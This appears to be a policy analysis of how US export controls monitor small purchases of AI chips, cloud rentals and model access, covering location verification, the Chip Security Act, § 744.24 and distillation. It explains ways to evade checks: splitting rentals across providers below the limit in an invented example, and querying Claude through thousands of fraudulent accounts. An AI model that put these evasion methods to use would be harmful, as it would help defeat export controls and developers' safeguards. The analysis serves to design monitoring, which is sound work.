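IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate may be realistic if the landmarks run on rented cloud servers, as they did in the H100 demonstration. Either way, checking one more chip costs almost nothing, regardless of how many chips its owner has. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than location verification in any of the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated.

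A good reply from a chip also proves less than a visit can. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to using location as the only check, but a weaker one if the aim is just to find chips that have been shipped to Shenzhen.

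### Chips that don't answer

A chip can reply only if it has power, a network connection and the right software. Avellar notes that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when much of the smuggling happens. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments at high risk of diversion. But a smuggler who repacks the servers may leave the tracker behind with the box.

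If a chip doesn't respond to a location check after delivery, it may be behind a firewall in China, or it may just be in storage. Large data centers run their chips nearly all the time to recover the cost, so a few dozen unresponsive chips out of 8,000 look like ordinary repairs, while a thousand look alarming. The chips in a single server all respond or all fail to, and a failure can have an innocent cause. A university may switch its server off for the summer, and a hospital may keep one off the internet to protect patient records.

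BIS can't ignore servers that don't respond to a location check, because a smuggler could then evade the check by unplugging the network cable. It also can't treat every server that doesn't respond as smuggled. If 2 percent of 20,000 small owners missed a check each month for innocent reasons, BIS would have 400 cases a month, or 4,800 a year, more than twice the number of end-use checks it now makes.

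A longer interval between checks would help. BIS could require a small owner to connect the server once every three months, at a time BIS chooses, and let the owner report planned shutdowns in advance. Owners with offline machines could use a video call or a visit instead. But a smuggler who shipped a server the day after a check would have three months before anyone noticed. That seems acceptable for eight chips, since BIS would still learn that they had vanished, which it usually doesn't now.

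Designers could go further and make chips stop working unless they regularly confirm their location. Smuggled chips would then lose much of their value, but a network failure could also shut down a law-abiding laboratory, and foreign buyers would have to trust the US government not to disable their hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

No law in force requires proof of an AI chip's location. The main proposal to require it is the Chip Security Act. Its House version, H.R. 3447, cleared committee on March 26, 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote as 42 to 0. Neither chamber had passed the bill at that point.

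The act's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered it as an amendment in June. The negotiated defense bill, released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the bill, so the act was close to becoming law but had no legal force.

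The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out how the act would work, though negotiators may have changed details since. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can take several forms:

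- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all of its chips are accounted for
- signal-delay checks through trusted landmarks

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or hardware changes, and it excludes chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centers.

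Small purchases aren't exempt, but Commerce could exempt them because it would be free to vary the mechanism. Without an exemption, small foreign buyers could have fewer options than large American ones. For example, Microsoft could vouch for its own chips in Malaysia, but a Malaysian university probably couldn't unless Commerce named it as reliable. Otherwise, the university would need an audit or chips that respond to landmarks.

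Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, worries in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could come at regular, predictable times, which would let owners bring chips back before the auditor arrives. Commerce could fix this by requiring random dates in its regulations. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. The original bill allowed 180 days, but under the June text, a law signed in late December 2026 would not require a final rule until the end of 2027.

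The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to require ten more BIS employees to write rules, process licenses and prepare reports, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people couldn't also follow up on thousands of servers that aren't reporting, so most of that work would fall to exporters or auditors.

### Nvidia's position and industry's objections

Nvidia has moved toward location checks without endorsing the bill. In 2025 it acknowledged that a system sending limited data on location and configuration was technically feasible. That December it announced optional monitoring software that data center owners install themselves and that can report where their chips are. The software helps honest owners find lost equipment, but smugglers won't install it.

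The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software are strong evidence that the basic technique works, but it's less clear whether it works reliably on millions of chips.

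Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for a device with a built-in way to read encrypted messages. Supporters answer that a landmark can determine only a chip's identity and rough distance, and has no access to the data on it. This answers most of the privacy concern, since BIS already expects exporters to know the buyer's address. It does less to address the security concern, because any software that responds to outside requests gives attackers something new to probe, and owners would have to trust Nvidia to write it well. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches or hidden access and has argued against adding them, but delay checks don't require either one.

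The objection that tracking would lose sales is the hardest to assess. Foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might buy from Huawei, and China's government has already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. Beijing also denounced the package of chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, expects sales to rise instead, because BIS could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went. Huizenga's amendment partly provides for this by asking Commerce to recommend looser rules for chips with security mechanisms. A small buyer in Malaysia would probably prefer a chip that responds to location checks from a landmark to a two-month wait for a license, provided it gets that choice.

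### After a failed check

A failed check is a reason to investigate, starting by ruling out several common innocent causes. The owner may have moved to a new building, switched the server off or changed a firewall. A clerk may have mistyped a serial number. A repair can replace all eight chips in a server at once, after which none of the eight registered chips responds to a check. The owner may also have resold the server lawfully without telling anyone.

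Officials can test most of these without leaving the office. They can repeat the signal check at another hour, ask the manufacturer for repair records, and call the owner by video. If the owner says it sold the server, officials can then contact the new owner. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is in place, after a reasonable time for repairs. Such a rule would also require reporting evidence of tampering. Thirty days might be reasonable for a small owner, while permanent staff at a data center could answer within a week.

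If the explanation is unsatisfactory, CNAS suggests investigating the current owner and any previous ones, and visiting the site. Meanwhile, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which ends its access to license exceptions. It can also issue a temporary denial order, initially for up to 180 days, which bars the company from receiving American goods. Such an order seriously harms a cloud company that needs a steady supply of chips and spare parts.

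Penalties come last because they require proof of a violation. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale and don't require proof of intent.

None of this deters a front company that has no assets and has already received its eight chips, because its owner can abandon it and register another. BIS would do better to trace the missing company's links to other buyers and stop those buyers' pending orders before they ship.

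## Monitoring small purchases of cloud computing

A company that can't get chips past these checks can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Until November 2026 this was usually legal, even for a company based in China. The EAR now restrict it, but only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A cloud rental can therefore be much larger than most hardware purchases and still count as a small lot.

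### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the EAR. It confirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data to a remote server and gets results back receives no controlled hardware. BIS also took the view that foreign customers could run software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

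In 2009 most cloud customers ran websites and business software. Once they could rent enough chips to train a large AI model, the opinions left a gap. A Chinese company needed a license to receive a single H100 at its own subsidiary in Malaysia, but it could rent thousands from a Malaysian company. The 2,304 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 83 million if each matched a B200, which is more than the TPP of 5,000 H100s.

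BIS had made narrower attempts to control remote use. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 relied on certifications that covered access through rented infrastructure, according to JD Supra. For planned shipments of chips totaling more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first delivery. BIS never enforced that rule. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China calls for the recipient to provide its procedures for preventing unauthorized remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but it applies only to chips sold under the rule's licenses.

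*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. In November, Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity before the rules changed, according to a Reuters story based on three unnamed people and described in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). In that story, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to lock in capacity, and smaller AI developers considered doing the same in Southeast Asia.

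### What section 744.24 requires

The new section of the EAR, § 744.24, took effect on November 19, 2026. News summaries describe it as treating remote access as an export, but it works through the chips. A license is necessary when three conditions are met:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or computers that contain them, for use in a data center.
2. The data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there count too.
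3. The person making the shipment or transfer has "knowledge" of this at the time.

BIS reviews applications case by case, a more lenient policy than the presumption of denial it applies to shipping powerful chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, which includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a cloud company orders 4,000 chips and its only announced customer is Chinese, the server maker can't avoid the license requirement by not asking who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. But a seller who checked properly doesn't become responsible if the data center signs up a Chinese customer a year later.

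At that point the responsibility passes to the data center. Putting chips to a new use counts as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves them. An operator in Japan that bought chips for Japanese customers therefore needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator took no part in the original sale, so the rule also covers secondhand servers. Operators also cannot use the *de minimis* provisions, which normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content from the EAR.

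Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed, are exempt. BIS considers them less dangerous than advanced models. The exemption is hard to monitor because the same chips can be used for both. A retailer could rent 3,000 H100s for its recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model, and the contract and bill would look the same.

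Data centers that provided more than the limit to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to get a license. The deadline is February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by Nanos and colleagues. Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, so at that pace an operator would have to apply by about December 17, 2026.

The consequences for an operator that misses the deadline are less clear. Under the rule, it may "face future export restrictions", which could mean that BIS blocks its next order of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. This is understandable, since operators relied on BIS's own opinions when they signed the contracts for those deployments. The firm treats this provision's interaction with the recommender exemption as a separate issue. BIS's explanation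 covers the exemption directly after the deadline, which suggests that existing recommender services don't need a license either.

### How the 12 million limit adds up

The limit equals about 760 H100s, 333 B200s or 200 GB300s. It applies to each data center, or to a group of "linked data centers" taken together. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company that spreads one customer's job over two linked data centers with 500 H100s each has to count all 1,000 chips toward the limit.

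The wording is ambiguous about customers. BIS's summary of the rule refers to significant volumes of computing for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, while its fuller explanation refers to "an entity". There are two ways to read this:

- **Per customer:** each Chinese company can rent up to 12 million TPP at the site.
- **Site total:** all customers from the listed countries share the 12 million.

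The site total seems slightly more likely, because the limit is on "aggregate" TPP and a license requirement that depends on the data center's use would naturally cover all its Chinese customers. However, "aggregate" could also just mean adding up the chips that one customer rents. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how it aggregates as key issues for public comments. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The outside authorship may explain some of the loose wording.

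The difference matters for small rentals. If a hundred Chinese start-ups each rent eight H100s at one site, they use 800 chips together. The operator needs no license under the per-customer reading and could largely ignore customers of that size. If the site total counts, it does need one, so it has to find out where even its smallest customers have their headquarters. A cautious operator could avoid the problem by setting aside 750 H100s for customers from the listed countries and turning away any it can't serve with those chips. Morrison Foerster similarly suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to such customers.

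It is also unclear how to count chips that customers share. If two Chinese customers use the same 500 chips at different hours, the site never provides more than 500 at once, but an operator that adds up its contracts will get 1,000. The limit applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, so an engineer in Shanghai who rents chips for a personal project may fall outside it. It should still cover an engineer who rents chips for an employer, because the rule includes computing provided "to or for" a company, even indirectly.

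Under either reading, a customer's rentals from unconnected providers are not combined. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten such providers, or 7,000 in all, without any of the providers crossing the limit.

### An invented example with three providers

Suppose Juniper, an AI developer in Shanghai, wants 1,500 H100s. Together, these have a TPP of 23.7 million, nearly twice the limit. Juniper rents 500 from each of three unrelated cloud providers outside China, Finch, Heron and Lark.

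| Provider | Name on the account | H100s | TPP | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | Juniper | 500 | 7.9 million | A Chinese company |
| Heron | Juniper's Singapore subsidiary | 500 | 7.9 million | A Chinese parent, if it asks |
| Lark | A Dubai company secretly acting for Juniper | 500 | 7.9 million | A customer with no Chinese owner on record |

All three rentals are below 12 million TPP. Suppose Finch also rents 300 H100s to a Chinese games company. Its Chinese customers then rent 800 chips in total, or 12.6 million TPP. Finch needs a license under the site-total reading but not under the per-customer reading. Heron and Lark don't need one under either reading, unless they have other Chinese customers.

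Juniper could try to make the three sites work as one. Normally the chips in a training run exchange results constantly, which is slow over long distances. But in 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that trained a model on separate groups of chips with about 500 times less communication. If Juniper used something similar, the sites might count as linked data centers, even though Juniper had linked them and the providers had no agreement with each other. The rule's definition doesn't clearly settle this. Each provider would see regular data transfers to an outside address, but might not know that another data center was at the other end.

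To find the total, a regulator would need records from all three providers in a common format. The most important entry is the ultimate parent's name and registration number, which would connect Finch's customer with Heron's. The record should also include the source of the payments, the only information that might connect Lark's customer to the other two. The regulator would also need the chip model, the number of chips, and the start and end of each rental. Without the dates, it couldn't tell whether Juniper used 1,500 chips at once or rented 500 at a time from one provider after another.

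BIS currently has no such record. American-owned companies in the five high-risk countries avoid the hardware license only if somebody files monthly reports, but those reports appear to cover deliveries of chips rather than the customers who rent the chips. Even with better records, prosecutors would have to prove that Juniper divided the rental to evade the license, but companies often use several providers because no single provider has enough chips available or because one is cheaper.

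A reporting requirement could start well below the license limit. For example, if providers had to report every customer renting more than 64 H100s at once, they would report all three of Juniper's rentals. To avoid the reports, Juniper would need to use 24 providers, renting 64 chips or fewer from each. Training a model this way would be very awkward, but running a finished one would be reasonable, since separate groups of chips can answer different users' questions without communicating.

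### Monitoring without reading customers' work

Providers don't need to look at a customer's data or programs to measure how much computing it uses. The software that assigns chips to customers already records which account has which chips, because the provider has to send a bill. Four kinds of information are useful:

- **Identity and ownership.** The provider records the account holder, the payer and the ultimate parent, and links related accounts much as a hardware distributor would.
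- **Chip-hours.** These show total use, but not how many chips ran at the same time.
- **Chips linked at once.** A customer who asks for 512 chips on one fast network is probably training a model or running a very large one. A customer with 512 separate chips is more likely to be doing many small jobs.
- **Duration.** Training often keeps the same chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand for a finished model tends to rise and fall with its users' working day.

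Whenever a rental starts or grows, the provider can add up the TPP of all the chips that linked customers are using. If the total reaches, say, 80 percent of the limit, an employee can review the accounts before approving more. This is easier than tracking sold hardware because the provider keeps the chips. The provider can also end a rental within minutes, whereas an exporter can't recall a server it has already shipped to Shenzhen.

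Resellers make small purchases harder to monitor. If a provider rents 2,000 chips to a local telecom company, which divides them among its own customers, the provider sees one large, lawful client. The rule covers indirect access, so the provider has reason to ask who the final users are, but it relies on the telecom company to answer honestly. A contract could require resellers to report the parent company and peak use of every customer above a certain size.

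Usage patterns can mislead as well. Scientists also run long simulations on hundreds of linked chips, and a developer can divide a training run into shorter jobs. A provider can use the figures to decide which customers to call, but not to prove what a customer is doing.

### A limit on capacity and a limit on total use

TPP measures how fast chips can work, so § 744.24 limits how much capacity a customer can have at one moment, but not how long the customer can keep it. A limit on total use would count chip-hours, or TPP multiplied by hours if it had to account for differences in chip speed.

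The table compares the actual limit of 12 million TPP with an invented one of 500,000 H100 chip-hours a year.

| Rental | TPP at once | Chip-hours | Over the capacity limit? | Over the total-use limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 H100s for a year | 1.0 million | 560,640 | No | Yes |
| 750 H100s for a year | 11.9 million | 6,570,000 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s for 48 hours | 79 million | 240,000 | Yes | No |

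The 64 chips use less than a tenth of the permitted capacity. A customer that rents them for a year gets more than twice as much computing as the customer that rents 5,000 for a weekend, but only the weekend customer's provider could need a license.

A customer can do a lot of computing below the capacity limit by renting chips for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its main model of December 2024, on Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100. The same number of chip-hours would take about five months on 750 H100s, or five years on 64. The leading models of late 2026 need far more computing than V3 did, so a limit of 760 H100s keeps a single rental well short of what they require. A company could still use such a rental to train smaller models, improve existing ones or test ideas for a larger run elsewhere.

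A capacity limit is much simpler to enforce than a limit on total use, because a provider needs to know only what its customers are using now. A limit on total use requires a year of history, and a customer can reset the count by opening an account under another name. Such a limit would also affect many harmless customers, such as a hospital that runs the same 64 chips all year. BIS could keep the license limit on capacity and use chip-hours only for reports. Providers would then notify BIS of customers headquartered in China that had used more than 500,000 chip-hours in the past twelve months, but would not have to stop serving them.

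### Data centers inside the United States

The rule almost certainly doesn't cover data centers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the license as applying to data centers "wherever located", but elsewhere in the same document it refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers. The rule requires a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and none of these takes place when an American company buys chips for a building in Virginia. Bringing chips from Taiwan to Virginia is an import, and in-country transfers take place only within foreign countries.

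Other rules leave the same gap. CM Trade Law (2026) notes that the license requirement for hardware going to Chinese-headquartered companies covers destinations outside the United States. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips in the United States under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

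Treating American sites more leniently makes some sense, because American officials can inspect them and courts can order a provider to hand over its records or stop a service. But somebody first has to know that a customer is worth investigating. A company could avoid the 12 million limit by renting in Virginia instead of Malaysia, which weakens the rule considerably.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered part of this gap. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The rule had no minimum purchase size and included free trials. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

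The proposal rested on two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump signed the order on identifying cloud customers, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The requirement to report AI training came from President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule, even on the identity checks.

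In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme aimed more directly at AI, in which cloud providers would identify customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models, keep records of them and report risky cases. They argued that cloud access allows more precise control than chip sales, because a provider can limit the quantity and suspend the service at any time. Their scheme deliberately excluded small customers. Schneider and colleagues made a similar proposal that year, to adapt bank rules for cloud customers. Section 744.24 adopts a size threshold but applies it to each site, so it does not provide the shared view of customers that bank regulators have for large cash transactions.

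Congress could close the American gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access itself, not only the movement and use of chips abroad. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as legislation still to come. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, BIS will still have to write rules and choose a limit, and could keep the present one. The bill would also strengthen BIS's position if a cloud company challenged the November rule in court.

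### What monitoring costs providers

Metering adds little to a provider's costs because the billing system already does most of it. Checking who owns a customer costs more. If a check takes an hour of staff time at $150, it uses about a fifth of the $768 earned from renting out eight H100s for a weekend at $2 per chip-hour. Renting out the same chips for a year earns about $140,000, and the check uses about 0.1% of that.

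A provider can save money by checking customers in stages. Every customer could state the location of its headquarters and parent company when opening an account. Software could check the customer's name against the payment card, and staff could investigate ownership only when a customer first asked for more than eight chips, or when several small accounts seemed to be related. A company renting 750 H100s pays about $13 million a year, which is enough to justify a careful investigation.

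The burden would be greater for small providers. A large cloud company already has a compliance department, while a start-up renting out 200 chips may have nobody who knows the EAR. If the start-up's site has less than 12 million TPP and no links to other data centers, it can't exceed the limit whoever its customers are, so ownership checks add little under this rule. For the same reason, very small providers are attractive to a customer who wants to split a large rental across providers.

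### Effects on trade since November

The first commercial effects have been large. According to Nanos and colleagues, some operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for such projects. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't deliver servers the customers had already ordered. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the newsletter puts the AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

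The remote-access limit probably accounts for only part of the $12.58 billion. The license requirement for hardware going to the five high-risk countries took effect on the same day, and it can stop a server shipment no matter who rents the chips. Delayed contracts may go ahead once BIS grants licenses. The figure therefore measures how much business depended on Chinese demand or on the five countries, but not how much will be lost.

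Data center operators may also sell their chips, and officials who watch only new shipments from Nvidia's partners could miss those sales. An operator with 8,000 H100s may find it easier to sell them in several lots than all at once, and some of the buyers will be small and unknown. Most such sales in the five countries need a license, even if the chips don't cross a border.

Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's account of the SemiAnalysis article. The limit makes it difficult to rent a large training cluster abroad, but a company can run a finished model across many providers while staying below 12 million TPP at each. If this becomes common, the number of chips in any one rental will become a poorer measure of how much foreign computing Chinese companies use.

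### Privacy

Customers have good reasons to dislike identity checks and usage monitoring. A provider that keeps copies of passports and business records becomes a target for thieves. A journalist or political exile may need to rent a server without having their legal name stored where a government can search for it. Records of chip-hours can also reveal commercial secrets, since a competitor who sees a sudden rise in use might infer that a company has begun training a new model.

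A size threshold would address much of the privacy concern. Very few journalists need dozens of linked AI chips, so a rule could exempt ordinary web hosting and small rentals, which the January 2024 proposal covered. Providers can verify a document and then delete their copy, and they can report a customer's peak capacity without reporting its hourly use. They don't need access to the customer's files, prompts or models to do any of this.

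Commercial secrecy is harder to protect, because a regulator needs customers' names to match records from several providers. It could reduce the risk to secrecy by collecting reports once a quarter, after the most sensitive period has passed, but a company like Juniper would then have up to three months before anyone added up its rentals. Foreign providers may also face legal limits on what they can report. A cloud company in Germany must follow European data protection law even if its chips are subject to the EAR, and it may need a legal basis for sending details about individual customers to Washington. Company names and totals raise fewer problems under that law than personal data does, so the reports could leave out individuals unless they were renting on a company's behalf.

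Checks based on nationality can also become unfair. The legal test is where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but a hurried employee may reject anyone with a Chinese name or passport. That could exclude a Chinese student at a Canadian university who wants to rent eight chips, even though the student is not a company headquartered in China. Providers could reduce such mistakes by asking every customer the same questions and telling those they reject which answer was the problem.

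## Monitoring small purchases of model access

A company that can't rent enough chips to train a leading model can pay to query someone else's, often for about $20 a month. A single subscription is far too small to interest an export control officer, but the answers from thousands of subscriptions can help train a competing model.

### Weights and answers

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own chips, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. A trillion weights stored at eight bits each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A buyer gains nothing by splitting a purchase of weights into smaller ones, because an incomplete set is useless and one complete copy is enough.

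A customer who pays to query a model never receives its weights. Like a cloud provider, the developer can measure each account's use and end the service at any time, but it needs to know who is behind the account.

### What US law covers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a control on model weights, numbered 4E091, to the government's catalog. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 70 million hours to perform that many operations, or 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. BIS also gave American cloud companies a new warning sign to look for: a customer that is the US subsidiary of a foreign company and wants to take away the weights of an advanced model trained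 on rented chips.

BIS never enforced the control on model weights, and its November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes, so weights no longer have their own entry. Exporting them can still require a license, for example if the recipient is on the Entity List, but developers protect their best weights mainly because of their commercial value.

No US export rule in force appears to cover ordinary paid queries. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule as a measure on remote access to chips and servers, without mentioning queries. An answer could in principle count as an export if it contained controlled technical information, but help with ordinary programming doesn't count as one.

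Very large customers are a harder case because answering their queries can occupy many chips. If one Chinese company's queries kept chips totaling more than 12 million TPP busy in an overseas data center, BIS might argue that the operator was providing computing "to or for" that company. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, might give BIS a firmer basis for regulating queries, but BIS would still have to write a rule.

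So far the government has mostly offered developers help. In April 2026 the White House accused companies based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with the models' developers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This intelligence may help developers find suspicious accounts, but sharing it doesn't prohibit anyone from opening an account.

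### Whom the companies accept

In practice, developers decide who may query their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Since September 2025, its terms have also barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve. BIS has suspended a similar ownership test for companies on the Entity List, so Anthropic's terms are stricter than the law in this respect.

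Some developers also verify organizations. In 2025 OpenAI began asking business users to prove their identity with a government document before using its most advanced models. Each document could verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes it harder to set up many accounts, since each needs a different person's document.

Developers check more carefully when a capability is dangerous or an account looks suspicious. Anthropic doesn't offer the general public its Mythos models, which are especially good at finding security flaws. In February 2026 it said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. If an account seems to operate from an unsupported country or to resell access, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban customers who don't provide it.

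Careful checks on ordinary subscribers cost a developer too much. One hour of staff time at $150 uses up more than seven months of revenue from a $20-a-month subscription. A developer can afford to investigate a company that spends $1 million a year, but for everyone else it has to rely on software, payment details and whatever the customer enters in a form.

These are private terms, so somebody who breaks them normally loses an account and doesn't go to prison, unless they also committed a crime, such as using a stolen credit card. But a company can close an account the same day, without proving a violation in court.

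### Distillation through many accounts

The main way to turn many small purchases of model access into something large is distillation, which means training a weaker model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about competitors who do it without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a query and its answer) with Claude, an average of around 670 per account. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

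Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure for Alibaba at over 151 million between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two totals shouldn't be added. Anthropic also counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

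For some campaigns, Anthropic published enough to estimate how busy each account was. The last column assumes that every account was active every day.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |
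| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |

A programmer can easily exceed 26 exchanges before lunch. Only on Alibaba's busiest day would the average account have looked unusual by volume alone.

The campaigns were also cheap compared with buying hardware. If each of Alibaba's 151 million answers contained 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $7.5 million, excluding the cost of the questions. That is roughly the price of 33 eight-chip servers. The November limit on remote computing, about 760 H100s, probably wouldn't have applied, even if BIS counted queries and the data center were overseas. If an H100 produces 500 tokens a second across all its users, 3 million such answers a day would occupy about 140 H100s.

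These findings come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Outsiders can't check how Anthropic connected the accounts to particular companies, although it says that other firms saw some of the same activity. Independent evidence supports the general claim. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. An earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers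 doing the same. Google has reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

How much the student models learn is less clear. Anthropic reports that its own experiments improved a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it didn't publish a number that others could use as a threshold. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in the April memo that models built this way may not keep their abilities as developers get better at detecting distillation. Training and running a student model still takes chips, so distillation weakens the chip controls but doesn't make them pointless.

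### The September advisory and China's reply

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

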